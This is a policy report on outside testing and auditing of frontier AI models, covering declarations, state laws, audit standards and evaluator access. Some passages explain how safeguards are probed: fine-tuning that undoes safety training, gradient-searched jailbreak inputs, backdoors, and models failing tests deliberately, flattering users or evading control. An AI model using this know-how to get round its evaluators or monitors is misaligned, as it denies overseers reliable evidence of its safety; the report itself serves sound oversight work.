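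Most leading developers are therefore based in countries that stayed out. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks it will be very hard to create an international framework for evaluating commercial systems before the United States has a domestic one. Lametti's plan seems feasible if the guidelines are a condition of sale, since companies want access to these markets, but it would be less useful against risks that arise before a model is on sale anywhere.

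The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories on 9 November. The states include the UK, France and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

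The developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase weakens the commitment most. A developer that already works with several evaluators has to continue, but one that has never used any could argue that its existing practice is to use none.

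Two other passages are firmer. All the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This could matter a good deal, but mainly in countries that have such standards. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, though the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. That is a fair criticism of its enforcement, since the text has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments.

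### Government institutes and their legal footing

The UK's AISI, the best-known government tester, tests models only with their developers' consent. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator and lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

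The committee also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. If AISI finds a universal jailbreak and the developer replies that its account monitoring will catch anyone who uses the jailbreak, AISI cannot delay the release, even if its argument is better. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model and restrict its sale in some circumstances.

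A developer's consent may not be enough either, as events in autumn 2026 showed. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In a letter that September, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had since reversed its request. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

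A British statute would only partly solve this problem. As the committee observes, firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by selling it there later or not at all. For now, the government is still asking for companies' cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from around the start of December 2026, includes checks by independent experts among four "guardrails" that the Prime Minister wants other countries to agree on. It offers companies AISI's help with independent evaluation but does not announce a duty to accept it.

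AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members of this network of government institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The Paris Declaration recognises the network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable. The network has no power over developers, so each institute depends on the access its own country's laws or agreements provide.

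In early 2025, Singapore led a joint exercise in which members of the network tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. They chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and ten languages, including English, Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the responses.

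The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared the AI grader's verdicts with those of the human reviewers and found that its reliability varied. An evaluator who tests a model only in English, or who trusts an automated grader in every language, may therefore overrate the model's safety. The exercise is good evidence that institutes can agree on a method and share the work. It is weaker evidence that they can test the most capable closed models, because it used open-weight models, which anyone can test without the developer's permission.

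### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and China

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, recommends third-party testing as a way to build trust and compares it to the auditing of company accounts. According to the framework, industry and governments still have to develop common testing standards.

The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 to find out what such testing involves. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI in their products or services with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers generally could not rely on standard benchmarks, so they had to work out what could go wrong in each use and often create their own test data. They also found that AI graders were useful but needed human checks.

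The pilot tested applications rather than the underlying models, which makes it less relevant to the most severe risks. Testing whether a bank's chatbot answers mortgage questions accurately shows almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bank has no reason to pay for a test of that risk, and probably has no version of the model to run it on.

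Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide covers planning an attack, carrying it out and reporting the results. Outside specialists can join the red team or supply skills that the organisation lacks, but an organisation can also follow the guide using only its own staff. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no fines for developers that ignore such guidance.

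South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and mitigate risks, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator. Under a separate provision, companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must "endeavour" to obtain verification and certification in advance. A company that sought certification but found it too expensive might well meet this requirement. Fines under the Act cannot exceed 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

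A Chinese national standards committee released version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its use or its wider effects on society, and recommends measures against each, including testing. It is guidance and does not require developers to hire outside testers.

Under China's separate binding rules, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities since 2023. A provider can do the assessment itself or commission a third party. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested models themselves, largely on politically sensitive questions. A Chinese developer may therefore face a compulsory outside test that covers little of what AISI looks for.

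### What an ISO certificate covers

Developers can also cite certificates under international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. To be eligible for certification, an organisation must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, conduct internal audits, have its senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside certification body then audits it against these requirements.

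ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to certification bodies. Its requirements cover several topics, including what auditors must know about AI and how they should conduct an audit. A developer cannot be certified under it, but can ask whether its certifier meets it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a real outside check, but the auditors examine the organisation and can finish without prompting a model. For example, a developer's procedure might require staff to test each new model for biological risk and send the score to a committee. The auditors would look for records that staff ran the tests and that the committee met. If the committee saw an alarming score but approved the release under the developer's own criteria, the developer could still keep its certificate.

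The standard also predates much of the current concern about frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues class both it and the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894 as primarily addressing narrow AI systems. A certificate is still some evidence that a developer has an orderly process, and such a process makes test results more likely to reach the people who decide on a release.

### Ranking the texts

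The table ranks these texts from most to least demanding, based on how much outside evaluation they require of a developer and how open the developer must be about it. The ranking does not account for enforcement. The last column applies each text to a developer that commissions one small outside test of a frontier model before release and publishes nothing.

| Text | What compliance involves | One small test, nothing published |
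|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Independent external testing and public reports on significant releases | Arguably passes on testing, fails on reporting |
| Seoul commitments | External red-teaming for severe threats and a public account of outsiders' role | Passes on testing if the test was red-teaming for such a threat, fails on the public account |
| Paris Declaration | Support for independent evaluators where appropriate, and publication of non-sensitive findings | Probably passes on testing, doubtful on publication |
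| ISO/IEC 42001 | Outside audit of the management system | The test is neither required nor sufficient |
| OECD framework | Public answers to a questionnaire | Fails, but would pass by answering "no" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and a report to the ministry; an effort to obtain certification for high-impact AI | Passes if it reports to the ministry, even without the test |
| Guidance from Singapore, Japan and China | Nothing compulsory | Cannot fail |

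The September statement is not in the table because no company signed it. If companies had signed it, it would probably rank first, because it is the only text that asks them to give evaluators sufficient access.

South Korea's Act would rank first by legal force, since it is the only text in the table with fines, but it is among the least demanding on outside evaluation. The order of the first two rows is also debatable, because the Seoul commitments specify the threats that red-teaming should cover, while the Hiroshima code has the broader duty to publish.

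None of these texts sets a minimum for an outside test, so the small test causes the developer almost no trouble, but publishing nothing puts it in breach. Under the EU Code, by contrast, one small test would not cover every systemic risk, and the developer would need an exemption for the rest, but it might lawfully publish nothing if it reported to the AI Office.

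## Audits of developers' practices under American state laws and the White House accord

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and New York's law relies on disclosure. Six companies have promised the White House they will work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the promise is not legally binding.

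### How an audit differs from a model test

Suppose a developer commits in its safety policy to ask each new model 200 questions about handling viruses before release, and to hold back any model that answers more than 60% correctly. An outside evaluator could ask the model these questions. The evaluator's evidence would be the model's answers, and its conclusion would be a score, say 48%, together with the conditions of the test.

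An auditor would read the test logs, compare their dates with the release date, and interview the people who approved the release. The auditor would then judge whether the company followed its policy and, if not, whether the departure was serious.

An audit of a company's practices and an evaluation of its model can reach opposite results. If the company ran the test a week after release and the model scored 48%, the score is reassuring but the company broke its promise. An auditor should report the delay, because the next late test might find a problem.

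### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed combining the two activities as "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would need secure access to a lot of non-public information. Model tests would be part of the evidence, but the conclusions would be about the company as a whole.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
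- unintended behaviour, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal or makes harmful errors
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as software, because a sound test of one component can give a false impression of the whole system. For example, a filter on the public version of a chatbot might block every request for help with a cyberattack, while hundreds of employees use a version without the filter.

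Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
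- **AAL-3** would go further in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted. Brundage and colleagues don't consider it technically or organisationally feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any materially significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

The levels grade the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 audit can have damning findings. A clean result at AAL-1 is weak evidence if the company has something to hide. If the company ran the virus test twice and gave the auditor only the better result, an AAL-1 auditor might never learn of the other run. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find it, and an AAL-4 auditor would have to be certain that there was no hidden run, or at least none that could change the conclusion.

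Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that the conclusion expires when one of them stops being true. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, another review after any major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. None of the state laws requires as much.

### Disclosure in California and New York

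California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties to assess both those risks and its measures against them. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

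A developer can satisfy these provisions without using any third parties, as long as it is open about this. But SB 53 also penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that writes "an independent laboratory will test every model for biological risk" is therefore obliged to arrange that testing, whereas writing "we consider outside testing where appropriate" commits it to almost nothing. This gives developers an incentive to draft their frameworks cautiously, even though the law is meant to encourage good practice.

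New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template behind the laws of California, New York (as amended) and Illinois, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

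### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who conduct AI audits. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations".

The registration law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR would not have to register to measure what a model can do, but it probably would if a developer hired it to check whether the company was following the framework that SB 53 requires.

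To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The state will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules bar auditors with a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. A reasonable fee does not count. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's safety controls cannot later audit them. They also may not assign anyone who had a material role in the audit's subject matter at the developer within the past 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's red team until June could not audit that team's work in December, but could do so the following July.

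The law is weaker on jobs after the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept employment with the company while they take part in the audit, but they may as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Without a waiting period, an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient, even if no one discusses a job until the report is signed.

Each audit report must state the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, to the extent that these are within the audit's scope. The auditor must disclose what it did not assess and any material gaps in its access. Without that disclosure, someone reading a report that lists no problems couldn't tell whether the auditor had found none or had seen no records. The report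 goes to the company, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards as meeting its independence rules. It also treats their reports as meeting the content rules if the reports address the required subjects. The independence rules include the competence requirement, so the profession's general duty of competence would govern an accounting firm's expertise in AI.

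SB 813 adds a second tier above registration. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses in its operations and management. The auditor may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the outcome. Once designated, it must report each year on its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

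The legal protection a developer could gain from an audit weakened as the bill went through the legislature. The original version would have given a developer a defence against liability if an approved body had certified the model that caused the harm. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

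Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer. For example, if an auditor warned that nobody was reading alerts about suspicious accounts, and a customer used the model to attack a hospital three months later, the plaintiff's lawyers would want to use the audit report against the developer.

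On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brings the timetable forward. The agency must now publish its application requirements and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 rather than 1 January 2028. It must also open the register in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations, developed with national experts. They were to cover whether verification organisations should check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether some of these organisations should work inside the companies. They were also to cover a "kill switch" verified by the government and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. Compulsory checks of frameworks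 would bring California's rules close to those of Illinois, but would probably need a new statute, since SB 813 expressly does not require developers to be audited.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

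The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This scope is much narrower than that of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and would give an Illinois auditor no reason to examine addiction to chatbots.

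From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, provide the state with summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor would examine them only as far as the developer's framework covers them.

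The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

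The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to implement them
- the audit's methods and the information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The Act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer's framework requires four tests before every release, and the developer releases five models in a year but runs only 19 of the 20 tests. If the missing one was the biological test of its most capable model, the omission could matter more than the other 19 tests together. An auditor who counts tests would probably find substantial compliance, but one who weighs the danger would disagree. The Act leaves the choice between these approaches to professional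 judgment.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It is unclear whether the state can insist on the full report. Section 10 gives officials access "with redactions", but Section 15 exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to hold some.

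A developer can also comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal text must require independent audits that are substantially as strict as those in the Illinois Act. A developer that chooses this route but doesn't meet the federal standard violates the Act. Federal guidance that is otherwise optional could therefore become enforceable in Illinois.

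### What one developer owes

The table lists the main duties of a hypothetical developer that is based in California and also operates in New York and Illinois. Its revenue was $600 million in 2025 and has been every year since, and it has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| From | State | Duty | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risk assessments and third parties' involvement with each new model | The public |
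| January 2026 | California | Report critical incidents within 15 days; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| January 2027 | New York | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State regulators and the public |
| January 2027 | Illinois | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs; report critical incidents within 72 hours; send summaries of risks from internal use | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
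| January 2027 | Illinois | Publish a report with each new model | The public |
| January 2028 | Illinois | Publish and follow a safety framework | The public |
| January 2028 | Illinois | Retain an auditor each year; release a summary and a redacted report | The public, the agency and the attorney general |

The developer could probably use nearly the same framework in all three states. The audit is the main addition, and Illinois sets no deadline for finishing it. If the developer hired an auditor in November 2028, the first report might not appear until well into 2029.

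A developer that skipped the audit would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or one six-hundredth of its annual revenue, for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A company that expected a very poor report might prefer to pay the penalty, but it would then have to explain to customers why it was the only large developer without an audit.

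A developer with revenue near the threshold can become subject to the audit duty one year and exempt the next. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and would have 90 days, until 31 March, before the audit duty began. If its revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would owe no audit in 2029, even if it was still selling the same model.

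California does not require our developer to be audited, but from 2029 the auditor it uses to comply with Illinois law may need to register in California. An auditor who checks a framework in San Francisco for Illinois's purposes also examines controls that the developer needs under SB 53, which could make this a covered audit under AB 1405. That bill exempts audits required by another statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". It is unclear whether this exemption applies, because the Illinois duty begins in 2028, after AB 1405 takes effect but before the ban on unregistered audits, and the exemption may refer only to other Californian statutes. Registering would be safer until the agency clarifies this.

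### The White House accord and federal bills

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It adds no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The one-page document sets out four layers of control (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside party check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

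Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor or evaluator will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. This is closer to an audit than to a test of a model's capabilities. A company that hired a laboratory only to measure its model's knowledge of virology would not meet the commitment, because the result would not show whether any control worked. A red team that attacked the safeguards would provide part of the required assessment.

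The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The outside auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers provides for sharing them with the government or the public. A damning report could therefore stay inside the company, whereas Illinois law would require the company to publish at least a redacted version.

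The accord could not serve as the federal equivalent that Illinois allows. Even if a voluntary pledge counted as a guidance document, the Illinois Act requires any substitute to have rules for reporting critical safety incidents, and the accord's four layers contain none.

The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Congress has considered narrower ideas, such as Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act of 2024, which would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks of AI systems. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (June 2026) is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

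### Do audits without standards certify paperwork?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is no accepted equivalent for the safety of frontier AI. Malackowski and Malackowski conclude that Illinois requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of "internal controls" but does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor might read this as calling for a chart of who approves what, or for a demonstration that the company's monitoring software catches a simulated attacker.

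The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks. If the framework promises only to "assess biological risk by methods we judge suitable", an auditor can confirm only that the developer carried out an assessment and judged its methods suitable. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

In reply, the law firm Cooley (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended, and points to similar audit duties in the EU's Digital Services Act. This is a good answer to the claim that such audits achieve nothing. A company that promises a test and skips it, or appoints a safety officer whom everyone ignores, can satisfy a disclosure law until someone reveals the failure. An auditor with access to the company's records has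 a fair chance of discovering it. But an audit does not make a vague framework more specific, and Cooley's argument does not address that problem.

The history of financial auditing gives some support to each side. American securities law began to require independently certified accounts in 1933, but the accounting profession did not formally adopt generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. The requirement helped to create the profession. In the meantime, though, the drug company McKesson & Robbins passed its audits for years while reporting millions of dollars of nonexistent inventory, because normal practice did not require auditors to check inventory in person.

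An AI auditor who reads test reports without rerunning any tests would be in a similar position. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California moved away from a similar idea in SB 813. An earlier version of the bill included a state commission on AI standards and allowed covered audits to assess a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law limits covered audits to the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It leaves the agency to identify existing standards with the help of working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies.

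It seems right to start auditing before the standards are settled, because auditors will learn what to look for partly by doing the work, and Illinois requires reports to disclose their methods, which will let others criticise those methods. For the first few years, readers should treat a clean report as evidence that a company kept the commitments in its framework, and read the framework to see what those commitments are.

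## What access evaluators are given

The Illinois Act entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need. People who test models need something similar from the developer, and their access has five parts:

- the version of the model, which may have all of its safeguards, some or none
- the interface, which may allow only questions and answers or may expose the model's internal workings
- information about how the developer built, tested and protected the model
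- time
- computing budget, including any limit on the number of queries

A developer can give generous access in one of these respects and limited access in another. An evaluator who has three days with a model without safeguards may learn less than one who has a month with an ordinary account.

### The version of the model

A publicly available model usually has several safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers may block dangerous prompts or answers. Testing the model with these safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get from it. But if it refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards.

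If the developer switches off the classifiers, the evaluator can see whether the model still refuses. A helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse, shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated every safeguard. AISI's Zero Energy test served a similar purpose because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also lists checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in its training. Comparing them could show when a dangerous ability appeared.

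Evaluators also need to test a version of the model that resembles the released one. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer describe the released version. Some changes are accidental. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator.

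### The interface

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies evaluators' access to AI systems on a scale borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further).

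**Queries** can show that a model does something dangerous. They cannot show that it never does, because nobody can try every input.

**The chain of thought** is the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. It can help an evaluator distinguish an inability to solve the problem from deliberate failure. It is imperfect evidence, since the reasons in the text often differ from the process that produced the answer.

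**Log-probabilities** show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Certainly". An evaluator who only reads replies would see this about once in 1,000 tries. If the interface displayed the probability, the evaluator could read it from a single query. But that probability covers only one opening, and the model could comply using many others.

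Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An evaluator who could only write prompts might have concluded that the model lacked the suppressed abilities.

**Gradients** show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the output. Software can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, including some that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

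**Activations** are the values a model computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Querying the model only yields examples of it flattering users or not. With activations, an evaluator can check whether the model's internal state differs between self-described conservatives and liberals. If the evaluator finds no difference, the model probably isn't adapting to their politics, though the detection method may be too weak to find one.

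**A copy of the weights** adds little to these techniques, because a developer could let evaluators run any procedure on its own servers without letting them copy the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The main advantage of a copy is that the developer can't watch the tests, slow them down or alter the model.

Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues class access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data is grey-box access for Charnock and colleagues and white-box for Casper and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues put fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with helpful-only models. Evaluators should therefore list what they could see and change, because readers learn little from the term "grey-box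 access" alone.

### Information, time and computing budget

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four kinds of useful information: the training data, how the developer has set up the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For test results, minimal disclosure might be a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts. Evaluators can use the transcripts to check whether a low score in biology came from ignorance, refusals or a software bug.

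According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Short access periods were still a problem in 2026, when SecureBio got four days with Astra.

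A small computing budget can also make a capable model fail. Brundage and colleagues describe "crushingly low rate limits" and software faults that appear only after a test has run for hours.

Extra access of one kind can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, log-probabilities can save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read them. And a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) is very hard to find with queries alone, even with the full training data.

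### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose, as an illustration, that a safeguard fails on 0.5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n.

If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of independent attempts, an evaluator has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of seeing at least one failure in 100 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 1,000. An evaluator limited to 100 attempts would probably see no failures and might report that the safeguard had held every time.

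Finding no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate were 3%, about one evaluator in 20 would still see no failures in 100 attempts. If the rate were 0.3%, about one in 20 would see none in 1,000 attempts, so making ten times as many attempts lets an evaluator rule out failure rates about ten times lower.

An evaluator needs 598 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.5% of attempts. This is easy if each attempt is a short prompt. But if each attempt were a long agent run costing $168, like the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, the total would be about $100,000.

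The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are often related. If an evaluator writes ten requests and rewords each 100 times, and the safeguard treats all versions of a request alike, the 1,000 attempts count as only ten. The chance of finding a failure then falls from 99% to about 5%. On the other hand, a skilled red team learns from each refusal, so its later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

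The developer might close an attacker's account after 30 suspicious prompts. A 0.5% failure rate could be tolerable with such monitoring but much too high without it, so an evaluator should find out whether its own account is exempt from the usual monitoring.

### Is black-box access enough?

A January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues started much of the current debate. At that time, as far as was publicly known, external evaluators of the leading proprietary models mostly had only black-box access and limited documentation. The paper argues that black-box access makes it hard to study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that the results depend heavily on which inputs the evaluator chooses. It concludes that evaluators should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

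A working algorithm auditor disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), and argued that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, while engineers should find the cause. On this view, an auditor who finds that a hospital's algorithm treats black patients worse doesn't need to know why. The auditor also doesn't need to invent inputs, because the company has records of how the algorithm treated real people.

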